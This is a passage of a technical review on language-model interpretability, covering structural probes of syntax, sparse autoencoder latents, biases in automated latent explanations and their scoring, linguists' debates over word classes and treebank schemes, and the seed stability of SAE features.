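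In the worked example, a determiner arc has length 1 whichever noun it attaches to. Real arcs seem to depend more on the words they connect, and Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. This dependence resembles the way latents fragment by word. But the limit could also come from the probe, which uses one matrix with 64 output dimensions for all heads and may fit common kinds of heads best. Relations with varied heads may also differ from the rest in other ways, and 42 relations are too few to separate many causes.

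### Probe accuracy and grammatical behavior

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, models with more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model, applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, and checked whether the probes' accuracy predicted how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair.

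Over the whole BLiMP benchmark, structural-probe accuracy explained about 5 percent of the variation in scores between models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A probe that predicts each word's head explained none. Of BLiMP's thirteen phenomena, only anaphor agreement (*themselves* or *herself*) showed a significant relationship, and only with two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that even this one reflects syntax. Their control probe, trained to recover distances between context-free word vectors, strongly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so a probe can correlate with a grammatical task without measuring grammar.

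Whole trees contain many arcs that don't matter for a particular test, so the researchers also looked at single arcs. For subject-verb agreement, for example, they checked whether the probe connected the subject to the verb. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together on only 40 to 60 percent of pairs. If the probe finds the arc half the time, the two would match on 50 percent of pairs by chance, however accurate the model is.

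These results are strong evidence against using probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability, but weaker evidence that the models do not use the tree. With 32 models, a modest relationship could go undetected, and the estimated slope was positive for the structural probe. Also, the probe uses the activations at the verb itself, so in left-to-right models it could detect an arc that forms only after the model has made the prediction that BLiMP scores.

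Hanna and Mueller's parse probe did match the model's preferred readings of garden-path sentences, but they compared sentence types within one model. Distances could track the tree within a model without predicting which of two models is better at grammatical agreement.

### Latents for words in positions

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, from August 2026, starts from a different idea of how vectors store structure. It uses tensor product representations, in which a sentence is a set of fillers (words) bound to roles (positions such as subject). Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Binding them multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table of products written f ⊗ r. The table for *the actor will see the chef* is

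T = f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object.

Binding distinguishes this sentence from *the chef will see the actor*, which would have the same representation if the word vectors were simply added. The model's activation vector is then assumed to be a linear function of the table, x = W vec(T) + c, where vec(T) lists the table's entries in a single column.

The derivation of an SAE latent runs these steps in reverse. A regularized inverse of W recovers an estimate of T from x. Multiplying the estimate by a vector u, chosen to give 1 with r_subject and 0 with every other role, returns the vector of whichever word is the subject. The last step compares that vector with the one for *actor*:

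z = ReLU(f_actor · Tu).

The steps before the ReLU are all linear, so together they are equivalent to one row of an SAE encoder plus an offset. The resulting latent should activate most strongly when *actor* is the subject.

The experiments use a single template, *the [subject] will [verb] the [object]*, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, which gives 159 concepts (77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs). For three language models, the SAEs' input was the last layer's activations at the final period. For three embedding models, it was the single vector that the model produces for the whole text. The experiments use ordinary TopK SAEs, supervised SAEs with an extra loss term that ties each latent to a concept, and constructed SAEs built directly from the fitted word and role vectors. An SAE's quality score is the average of its latents' AUCs, each computed for that latent's concept.

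| Model | TopK quality | Supervised quality | Constructed quality | Variance explained, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

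The constructed latents clearly track their concepts. The reconstruction scores support the theory less convincingly, because the filler-role model itself explains only 64 to 74 percent of the variance in the three language models. The constructed SAEs do better because their latents can take graded values, so they can fit differences that the theory leaves out. The derivation also does not guarantee a sparse code. If *actor* and *dancer* have similar vectors, the latent for *actor* as subject will also be active when the subject is *dancer*. The TopK SAEs chosen for the language models had 64 or 128 active latents, although each sentence contains only three concepts.

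A test on new combinations provides better evidence. The researchers kept seven nouns out of subject position and seven others out of object position during training, then tested sentences with those combinations. In the three embedding models, the filler-role model still explained an average of 95.1 percent of the variance, compared with 97.3 percent for familiar combinations. A list of 159 unrelated concepts could not account for the new combinations, since it would have no entry for *professor* as a subject. So the word-in-position latents seem to have internal structure that an ordinary list of latents doesn't show.

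Some causal evidence also comes from a test in which language models completed *the student will be seen by the …* after a sentence that named the person who would see the student. Changing the activations by the calculated difference between two subjects had nearly the same effect on the answers as copying activations from another sentence. Across the layers and positions of OLMo 2 13B, the effects of the two interventions had a correlation of 0.9998, although positions where neither had an effect helped raise this figure.

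The roles may not be grammatical. The subject is always the second word in the template, so a role vector for "second word" would work equally well. Including passive sentences in the training data would help separate the two.

The template also prevents a general subject latent from appearing. If f̄ is the average noun vector and r̄ the average role vector, a binding f ⊗ r splits into

f̄ ⊗ r̄ + (f − f̄) ⊗ r̄ + f̄ ⊗ (r − r̄) + (f − f̄) ⊗ (r − r̄).

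These parts have the same form as the four terms that Houghton and colleagues used for nouns in treebank text: the overall average, the noun, the role, and the combination of noun and role. A latent for subjects in general would represent f̄ ⊗ (r − r̄). That part never varies, because every sentence in the template has one subject and one object, so the constant c absorbs it.

### Whether the two pictures compete

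Distances and sparse directions can describe the same activations. If an SAE reconstructs two words well, the difference between their vectors is approximately D(zᵢ − zⱼ), so the structural probe's distance is

‖BD(zᵢ − zⱼ)‖².

Latents with equal values on both words cancel, as the determiner latent did in the worked example. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* cites a similar explanation for why the structural probe works on BERT, in which the difference between two word vectors encodes the syntactic relation between the words.

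Binding could reconcile shared labels with correct distances. Suppose the arc to *The* has the direction det ⊗ nsubj and the arc to *the* has the direction det ⊗ obj. These products are perpendicular whenever nsubj and obj are, so the squared distance between the determiners is 4 again. The two subjects in the *said* sentence also return to their correct distance of 3. A different linear map could discard the second factor and leave det in both cases, which is the shared direction that the polar probe is designed to find. The two adjectives in *the famous old song* would still coincide unless something else, such as word order, kept them apart. This only shows that the two pictures are compatible. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* leaves syntax trees to future work, and there are too many possible paths for all of them to be exactly perpendicular in 128 dimensions.

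The pictures do differ on whether arcs with the same label share a direction, and researchers could test this with the two determiners. A structural probe normally learns to put them at a squared distance of 4, so researchers would have to leave such pairs out of its training and then measure their distance. A squared distance near 4 would favor separate directions or bound labels, and one near 2 would favor one direction per relation. Researchers could also apply the probe to an SAE's reconstructions. If it recovered much worse trees from these than from the original activations with random errors of the same size added, most of the information about the tree would lie in what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

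Intervening on *song* in *The guitarist knew the song* could test which description matters for the model's predictions. One edit would increase the squared distance between *song* and *knew* in the probe's space from 1 to 2 while keeping the subject and object latents fixed. A second edit of equal strength would change those latents while keeping the distance fixed. If only the second edit made *was* more likely as the next word, the distance would be a by-product of the latents. If only the first did, the SAE would have missed the part of the representation that the model uses.

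## Why automated explanations may favor words over structure

Researchers have compared very few latents with a treebank. Most of the others have only an automated explanation, a phrase or sentence that a language model wrote after reading texts on which the latent fires. Neuronpedia, a public website, collects these explanations for the SAEs of many models. Anyone who searches it for latents that mark subjects or relative clauses has to trust that the language model recognized those structures.

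There are good reasons to suspect that an automated explanation would often name words when a latent responds to grammatical structure. Some published explanations make this mistake, but others make the opposite one and name a grammatical category when the latent responds to a word.

### The explanation pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the usual pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 passages of 32 tokens in which that latent fired, and asked it to describe the pattern briefly. Markers surrounded the active tokens, and a list after each passage gave the strength of each activation.

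A language model (the scorer) received each explanation along with 100 passages in which the latent fires and 100 in which it does not. In the detection test, the scorer decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens fit the explanation. In simulation, an older test that takes more compute, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

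The median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random explanations scored 0.51 on both.

### A latent for direct objects

Suppose a latent fires on every direct-object noun, such as *song* in *The guitarist knew the song*, and on nothing else, and the explainer labels it "nouns". A fuzzing test then uses 100 objects and 100 random tokens on which the latent does not fire. The scorer accepts all 100 objects. If a fifth of the random tokens are nouns, it also wrongly accepts those 20. It judges 180 of the 200 tokens correctly, so "nouns" scores 90 percent.

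If the 100 negatives are instead nouns that are not objects, the scorer accepts all of them. It then classifies only 100 of the 200 tokens correctly, so the same explanation scores 50 percent, no better than guessing.

With a perfect scorer, the explanation "direct objects" would score 100 percent in both tests. But recognizing objects requires some parsing, and scorers make mistakes. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical scorer that always recognizes nouns but misjudges whether a noun is an object one time in five.

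| Explanation | 100 random negatives | 100 nouns that are not objects |
|---|---|---|
| "Nouns" | 90% | 50% |
| "Direct objects", perfect scorer | 100% | 100% |
| "Direct objects", imperfect scorer | 88% | 80% |

With random negatives and an imperfect scorer, the wrong explanation scores higher than the right one, so a researcher who generated several explanations and kept the highest-scoring one would choose "nouns".

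Detection would expose this mistake. Nearly every passage of 32 tokens contains a noun, whether or not it contains an object, so "nouns" would score close to 50 percent. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason, and the two scores differ in the same way for one of their latents for Gemma 2 9B. Its explanation, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The latent fired on *is* in *this is needed* and *this is technically correct*, but not in a sentence containing *is better in the long run*. Both activating examples have *this* before the verb, so the latent may respond to *this is* rather than to linking verbs in general.

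### Negatives that are too easy

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a latent fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, because the word seldom appears in them. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, a latent that fires on the expression *under someone's belt*, as in *with ten wins under her belt*, but was explained as "belt". This explanation did well on ordinary text, because the strongest activations fell on passages with the word *belt* and few other passages contained it. The mistake appeared only when a language model used the explanation to write new texts about belts, which did not reliably activate the latent.

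*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) measured a related problem in image models by checking how often different scores fell when a label became too broad. Recall never fell, while correlation, the score used in simulation, fell in 99 to 100 percent of cases when calculated on all the data. To save money, many studies calculate correlation on a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones, but then it fell only about half the time. This mixture also raises the scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports significantly lower scores when the test uses only random text.

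Harder negatives are the obvious remedy. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test explanations on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. They say that existing explanations tend to be too broad, and that their negatives expose biases in existing methods. For grammar, though, the kind of similarity matters. If a latent activates on direct objects, the best negative for *The guitarist knew the song* is a sentence such as *The song ended*, where the same noun is a subject. A sentence on a similar topic, such as *The singer recorded an album*, also contains an object and would activate the latent.

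Easy negatives favor any explanation that covers all the activating examples without covering much else, whether it names a word, a topic or a part of speech. They hide the difference between a part of speech and a relation in the worked example, and between a word and an expression in the *belt* example.

### What the explainer sees

An automated explanation depends on which examples the explainer is given. If a latent for grammatical objects fires most strongly on *door*, *car* and *phone*, and the explainer is given only the strongest examples, "everyday things" is a reasonable description. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on the strongest examples were more specific than those based on examples from the whole range of activations, but often failed on weaker activations. Scoring that also uses only the strongest examples would not reveal this failure.

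However, a more specific explanation is not always a more lexical one. For one latent, the strongest examples led the explainer to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range led to an explanation that also mentioned *buff*, *buffs* and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.95 on fuzzing, compared with 0.80 for the first explanation. The latent seems to respond partly to spelling, and the strongest examples made it look more conceptual than it is.

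The display could favor words more consistently, because it gives the explainer marked tokens but no parse. The explainer can arrive at "nouns" or "everyday things" from the marked tokens alone, but to arrive at "direct objects" it has to work out the structure of each passage and identify that the marked nouns all have the same relation to different verbs. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues includes an optional step-by-step prompt that instructs the explainer to look for patterns first in the marked words and then in the surrounding text, but this prompt did not improve the scores.

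Puri and colleagues compared markers with a list of words and their activation values. The list gave slightly better explanations, but it contains no more syntactic information than the markers do. Quality filters can add to the problem. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs a language model that judges latents to treat the most active span as the primary evidence and to require supporting evidence to be close to it. The instructions allow context to change a word's function, but the verb that makes a noun a subject or object may be many words away.

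### Explanations based on what a latent does

An explanation based only on the texts that activate a latent leaves out the latent's effect on the output, which may be the clearest sign of its grammatical role. A latent for plural subjects may fire on hundreds of unrelated nouns but have a simple effect, making *are*, *were* and *have* more likely.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave the explainer this kind of information. In one method, they multiplied a latent's direction by the matrix that converts activations into next-token scores, then listed the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. In another, they increased the latent's activation on random prompts and listed the tokens whose scores changed most.

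In one test of the explanations, the model wrote texts while either the latent in question or one of two random latents was amplified. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts fit the explanation, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, explanations from activating texts succeeded 49 percent of the time and explanations from the token lists 57 percent. Explanations from activating texts did better when the test was whether an explanation could be used to write texts that activate the latent. Explanations that combined both kinds of information did best overall.

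Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 latents for which both had passed the tests. The explanations were similar for 41 percent of the latents. For another 23 percent, the output-based explanation was more abstract, which suggests that activating texts sometimes make a latent look narrower than it is. However, their example is about birdwatching, and they did not look at grammar separately.

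Output information may help with plural subjects but not with every category. The explainer still receives it as a list of tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their methods can describe only what the vocabulary can express. They expect difficulty with latents that represent position. A direct-object latent might have the same problem, since objects can be followed by periods, prepositions, adverbs and conjunctions, and many of these can follow other nouns too.

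### Mistakes in the other direction

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, report a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-5 had explained as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" They had a language model write a sentence from this explanation, but the latent did not fire on the result, which contained *checks*, *signs* and *sends*. Their own explainer described the latent as responding to film titles with the word *Hates*. A text with three such titles, all invented, produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia.

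Here the explanation named a grammatical category, but the latent responded to something much closer to a specific word. A standard score could still be high despite this mistake, by the same arithmetic as in the worked example. *Hates* is a third-person singular verb, so the explanation covers every activating example. If such verbs make up 3 percent of the random tokens, the explanation would classify 197 of 200 tokens correctly, a score of 98.5 percent. The text that He and colleagues show contains no other verb in the same position, so the latent might also fire on *Loves* in a title.

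*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar cases with an agent-based explainer. GPT-5 proposes four explanations for a latent, writes a text to test each one, checks the activations, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. One unit of a transcoder for Qwen3 4B was first explained as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It did not fire on *won't* or *don't*, so the agent narrowed the explanation to *can't*. Another unit's explanation changed from land-based habitats and animals to the word *terrestrial* and its fragments.

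Han and colleagues tested 120 units from three models, ten in each of four layers per model. They measured how often texts written from an explanation activated the unit, and the agent's explanations had a higher rate than the ordinary ones in every layer. In the last layer tested for GPT-OSS 20B, the rate was 0.67 with the agent's explanations and 0.12 with the ordinary ones. The gains were smaller when the task was to predict activations on existing text, and one layer showed no gain.

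These corrections suggest that ordinary explanations are often too general, which is the opposite of a bias toward words. But the tests behind them are also biased. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Regexes* that when a model writes new texts from an explanation, a slightly narrow explanation still scores well because all its texts activate the latent. When a model sorts existing texts, a slightly broad explanation scores well because it misses no activating examples. Explaining the direct-object latent as "*song* after *knew*" would therefore score perfectly on a test that uses newly written texts.

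The training method in *SAEExplainer* shares this weakness. It generates several explanations for each latent, has a language model write texts from each, and trains the explainer to prefer the explanation whose texts reach the highest activation. Naming the exact trigger word is an effective way to get a high activation, and the method does not penalize an explanation for covering only part of what the latent responds to. An agent could avoid this by also searching for activating texts that its explanation does not cover.

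Labels may also be too abstract outside grammar. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* argues that latents that appear to represent reasoning may instead respond to simpler properties that occur alongside it.

### Grammatical terms in weak explanations

Automated explanations often use grammatical terms. Paulo and colleagues print explanations for eight latents that fire on words in one news-style sentence, chosen without regard to their scores. All eight name a part of speech, as in "Adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency". Only one mentions subjects or objects, and it describes pronouns often "used as subjects or objects" without distinguishing the two roles.

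An explainer may therefore use grammatical terms without having found a grammatical pattern. Given examples from the whole range of one latent's activations, the explainer produced a vague explanation about prepositions, articles, and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing, barely above chance. Given the strongest examples, it produced an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. The explainer seems to have defaulted to grammar when it found no other pattern, since nearly any passage contains articles and prepositions.

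*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that many of the latents that scored low on its measure of interpretability had explanations that mixed grammar with punctuation, function words and XML. A count of Neuronpedia explanations containing "noun" or "verb" would therefore include some latents with no clear pattern, along with latents such as the one for *Hates*.

### High scores for untrained models

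Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score shows that a latent represents something the language model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights, some of which also had random token embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

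Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In Pythia 6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random models largely overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random was larger in small models such as Pythia 70M.

A model with entirely random weights knows no grammar, so its latents must get their high scores from something else. Heap and colleagues measured how far each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

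H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

where p(w) is token w's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A latent that fires only on *the* has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in this way, so their latents remained tied to one or a few tokens.

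This result shows that explanation scores don't distinguish single-token latents from more abstract ones. It does not show that single-token latents score higher, or that an explainer would describe an abstract latent in terms of words. Entropy can't identify grammatical latents either, because a latent for food would activate on many different tokens, as would a latent for grammatical objects.

### How strong the case is

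The evidence supports the claim that the usual tests are poor at distinguishing a word or part of speech from the same word or part of speech in a particular structure, but it does not support a general bias toward words. This weakness is serious for dependency relations, because identifying them depends on that distinction, and less serious for part-of-speech tags.

The most direct evidence of a problem with syntax is a footnote in which Hanna and Mueller call language models "poor annotators of syntactic features". It gives no scores and doesn't describe the errors, so it's unclear whether the models named words, chose the wrong grammatical category, or wrote something too vague to use. The counterexamples from *SAGE* and *SAEExplainer* are also weak evidence of how common each mistake is, because the researchers chose them to illustrate the advantages of new methods. Some latents are word-specific,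 so an explanation that names a word may be correct.

Boggust and colleagues designed a language for explaining latents. They examined thousands of latents by hand and added components to the language until it could describe all of them. It has components for exact strings, the forms of a word and fields of meaning such as colors, along with ways to combine them and restrict them to a context such as politics. It has no component for the object of a verb, although a sequence of words can approximate one. Explanations in this language were about as accurate as ordinary ones. This could also mean either that few latents represent relations, or that the people who described the latents weren't looking for relations and the tests didn't check for them.

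No one appears to have used treebank labels to measure whether automated explanations favor words over structure. Bondielli and colleagues note that studies based on strong examples and automated explanations provide limited evidence about linguistic categories, but they scored the latents against the tags and did not score explanations.

Researchers could run a simple first experiment without an SAE. They could take passages from a treebank, mark every direct object as if a latent had fired on it, and ask a language model for an explanation. They could do the same with subjects, all nouns and single words. Because they would know the correct answer in each case, they could check whether the explainer mistakes grammatical relations for words more often than it mistakes words for grammar. Adding the parse to half of the prompts would then show how much of the problem comes from how the examples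 are displayed.

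## Whether a mismatch counts against the latents or against the categories

Researchers have found no latent that fires on all nouns and little else, and Hanna and Mueller's latent for objects also fires on nouns in prepositional phrases. In such cases, the language model may represent the category well, and the SAE may have failed to isolate it. A mismatch therefore doesn't have to mean that the latents are poor units or that the treebank has the wrong categories.

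### Treebank labels as a fixed standard

When researchers decide what a latent stands for by looking at its strongest examples, those examples are unlikely to contradict their interpretation. Treebank labels provide an independent check because annotators assign them without having seen any latents. Bondielli and colleagues reach this conclusion from their own results and recommend testing claims about latents against categories grounded in linguistic theory.

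The labels also took a lot of careful work. *Prague Dependency Treebank* (Mikulová, Mírovský and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators spent almost 30 years on the Czech treebank of that name. They tagged 3.9 million tokens by hand and marked the surface syntax of 3.4 million, and the project used multiple annotation and automated checks to keep the labels consistent.

Consistent labels show that the guidelines are clear, but two sets of clear guidelines can divide the same words differently. Traditional Czech grammar and the Prague scheme have no determiners, but Universal Dependencies (UD) does, so when Mikulová and colleagues converted the treebank to UD, they had to decide which words to tag as DET. They chose the traditional pronouns that can agree in gender with a noun. The word *to* ("that" or "it") is therefore a determiner in the UD version even when it is the object of a verb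 and has no noun to determine. The verb *být* ("to be") is always tagged as a verb in the Prague scheme and almost always as an auxiliary in UD. A latent that fired on every traditional Czech pronoun would match the Prague tag exactly but split across two UD tags in the same sentences.

A mismatch is better evidence against a latent when no reasonable annotation scheme would group words the way the latent does. If a noun latent skips *dog* and *house* because those words have their own latents, no linguist would defend the resulting category. Some linguists might defend a category that combines objects of verbs with objects of prepositions, so a latent that groups them is weaker evidence of a fault in the latent.

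### Linguists' doubts about the categories

Linguists disagree about whether categories such as "noun" and "dative" are the same thing in every language. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, argues that they are not. He distinguishes descriptive categories, which belong to one language, from comparative concepts, which linguists invent to compare languages. He defines a dative case, for example, as a marker whose uses include marking the recipient of verbs such as *give*, provided the language marks the thing given differently. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both fit this definition, but each has many other properties, so he considers them similar in one respect rather than examples of a single category. Comparative concepts, he writes, are "not psychologically real" and can only be more or less useful.

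UD applies one set of labels to all languages, so under this distinction the labels look more like comparative concepts, and there is no particular reason to expect a latent for each. In *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, Reiner rejects the distinction and argues that comparative concepts are simply cross-linguistic categories.

Even if Haspelmath is right, a missing latent for English nouns would still need an explanation. He thinks speakers do form categories for their own language, and a model trained mostly on English could do the same. In multilingual models, by contrast, there is a benefit to sharing latents across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues found shared latents for gender and tense, but they used probes trained on UD labels, which favors categories that UD already has.

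Other linguists doubt that word classes are well defined even within one language. Linguists usually identify a class by the positions its members can fill. English adjectives typically come before a noun (*a happy child*), after a form of *be* (*the child is happy*) and after *very*. But *utter* can only come before a noun, and *asleep* normally can't. Croft, in *Comparative Concepts*, notes that linguists disagree about which tests to use, and repeats the charge that choosing among them is "methodological opportunism". In a reply to the linguist Bas Aarts, Croft argues that no principle can settle the choice of tests. He would instead define a category for each position in each construction, such as the position after *very*. These categories may have sharp boundaries, but they don't divide the vocabulary into parts of speech.

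Aarts defends word classes against this criticism. In Croft's summary of his view, classes have sharp boundaries, but some members have more of the typical properties than others, so *happy* would be a better example of an adjective than *utter*. Mansfield, in *Word classes*, agrees with Croft that applying the tests rigorously does not produce the usual classes, and turns to meaning and pragmatics to solve the problem. If meaning is part of what defines a noun, a latent for occupations is closer to the noun category than it seems.

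Croft's view would lead one to look for latents tied to constructions. If Aarts is right, an adjective latent might fire on both *happy* and *utter* but more strongly on *happy*. Scores that only count whether a latent fires would miss that difference, and no one seems to have checked whether activation strength rises with the number of tests a word passes.

UD's developers also treat the scheme as open to revision. *Constructions and Strategies in Universal Dependencies* (Nivre, 2025) proposes checking whether UD can represent the constructions that Croft describes across the world's languages. *UCxn* (2024) adds a layer of construction labels to UD treebanks and tries it on five families of constructions in ten languages. Researchers could score latents against these labels too.

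### One phrase with two possible heads

Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) is a variant of UD that treats many function words as heads. The two schemes analyze *The guitarist walked from the room* as follows, where depth is again the number of arcs from the root.

| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD | Depth in UD | Depth in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | guitarist | guitarist | 2 | 2 |
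| guitarist | walked | walked | 1 | 1 |
| walked | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| from | room | walked | 2 | 1 |
| the | room | room | 2 | 3 |
| room | walked | from | 1 | 2 |

UD links *walked* directly to *room* so that the tree looks the same in a language that uses a case ending instead of a preposition. SUD is meant to show such differences between languages. It also treats *room* as the object of *from*, which fits Hanna and Mueller's latent for objects and prepositional nouns better than UD does.

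Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, tested whether UD or SUD fits BERT and ELMo better. They trained structural probes on treebanks for 13 languages, once with UD trees and once with the same trees converted to SUD, and measured the share of words the probes attached to the right head. In BERT, the UD probes scored 3 percentage points higher at layer 7 and 4 points higher with a weighted average of all layers. For Italian and Japanese, the gap was over 10 points in some layers. Results for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish favored SUD, mainly in the early and late layers.

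Much of UD's advantage over SUD seems to come from the shape of the trees, so it may not show that BERT links content words directly, as UD does. A structural probe may just be worse at recovering tall trees, and SUD trees are taller, with an average height of 5.9 arcs compared with 4.2 for UD. The more SUD increased the height of a language's trees, the larger UD's advantage was, with a correlation of 0.82 across languages. Basque, Turkish and Finnish use few prepositions or postpositions, so their trees change little between the schemes.

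Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers, which adjust BERT itself during training. These found the right head for 89.9 percent of words with UD and 89.6 percent with SUD, so SUD trees are not harder to learn in general. The probes' higher scores with UD therefore reflect what one kind of probe can extract from BERT's existing activations. Even with probes, the gap can be small. In Russian, the BERT probes scored 71 percent with UD and 69 percent with SUD. When a probe does about equally well with two analyses of the same phrases, its success can't show that the model uses either one.

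### Latents as proposals for new categories

If treebank labels are partly conventions, researchers might use latents to find better ones. Peng and colleagues argue more generally that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance than for acting on known ones, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. SAEs have often done worse than simple baselines at detection, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the information an SAE loses when it reconstructs activations. SAEs have done better at discovery, as in a project where researchers looked for latents that predicted how much readers engaged with news headlines, then turned explanations of those latents into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did.

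Searching for a noun latent is a task with a known concept, so by this argument it tests SAEs where they are weakest. Peng and colleagues also value latents for being precise, which conflicts with using them to represent parts of speech, because a noun latent would have to ignore the difference between rabbits and other animals. A latent for *rabbit* helped show that a model had planned to end a line of verse with that word, which a latent for all animals could not have done.

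Peng and colleagues point out that once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label texts for it directly and no longer need the latent. A linguist could do this with "objects and nouns after prepositions" and test whether the category explains anything about English, even if the original latent was unreliable. Success would support the category as a description of English but leave open whether the language model has such a unit. To show that it does, researchers would need evidence that the latent is more than an accident of SAE training.

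### Dependence on the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder directions and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of them. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Overlap fell as the number of latents grew, and it was 30 percent for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents.

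Given that last figure, many of the 498 latents in Bondielli and colleagues' part-of-speech results might not reappear with another seed. They used an SAE of the same size and type as Paulo and Belrose's, for the same model, although theirs reads the residual stream and Paulo and Belrose's reads a feedforward layer.

Two of Paulo and Belrose's examples are close to grammatical categories. A latent for adverbs of frequency, such as *often* and *sometimes*, closely matched one in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.97. Another latent responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text. Its explanation also scored well (0.91 on detection), but its nearest match had a similarity of only 0.27 and an explanation about punctuation and short connecting words. Neither grouping is a UD tag, and both look like plausible discoveries. Someone with only one SAE couldn't have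 known that the first recurs and the second doesn't.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent in one SAE had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in about 75 percent of the other 95. This is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and the criterion looser. About 52 percent of the latents were stable, recurring in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and 10 percent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent. Both studies found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, but Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were worse at reconstruction.

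The stable latents give some support to the idea that SAEs can reveal categories missing from treebanks. Their automated explanations mention reflexive pronouns, *and* and *or*, *so as to* and similar expressions of purpose, and the pattern in *the louder, the better*. The last two are constructions of the kind Croft has in mind, and UD has no single label for either. Explanations of unstable latents more often mention spelling, such as words beginning with *Tro*. The word "phrase" appears in 32 percent of explanations for stable latents and 4 percent for unstable ones, while "substring" appears in 11 and 39 percent, respectively.

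These explanations need some caution because "phrase" often means a fixed expression such as *no longer* rather than a noun phrase, and the examples of stable latents also include ones for the single words *lock* and *firm*. Stable latents fire on only 0.44 percent of tokens on average, so most are far narrower than a major part of speech.

### The SAE as the weak link

The unstable latents can still capture real structure. Suppose some property varies in a plane, with examples spread evenly in all directions. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point equally well. But each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual threshold the SAEs share no latents, even though they cover the same plane.

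Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. The researchers then built artificial data from 100 known features and confined 20 of them to a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that confining features to a plane can make their latents unstable, but not that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

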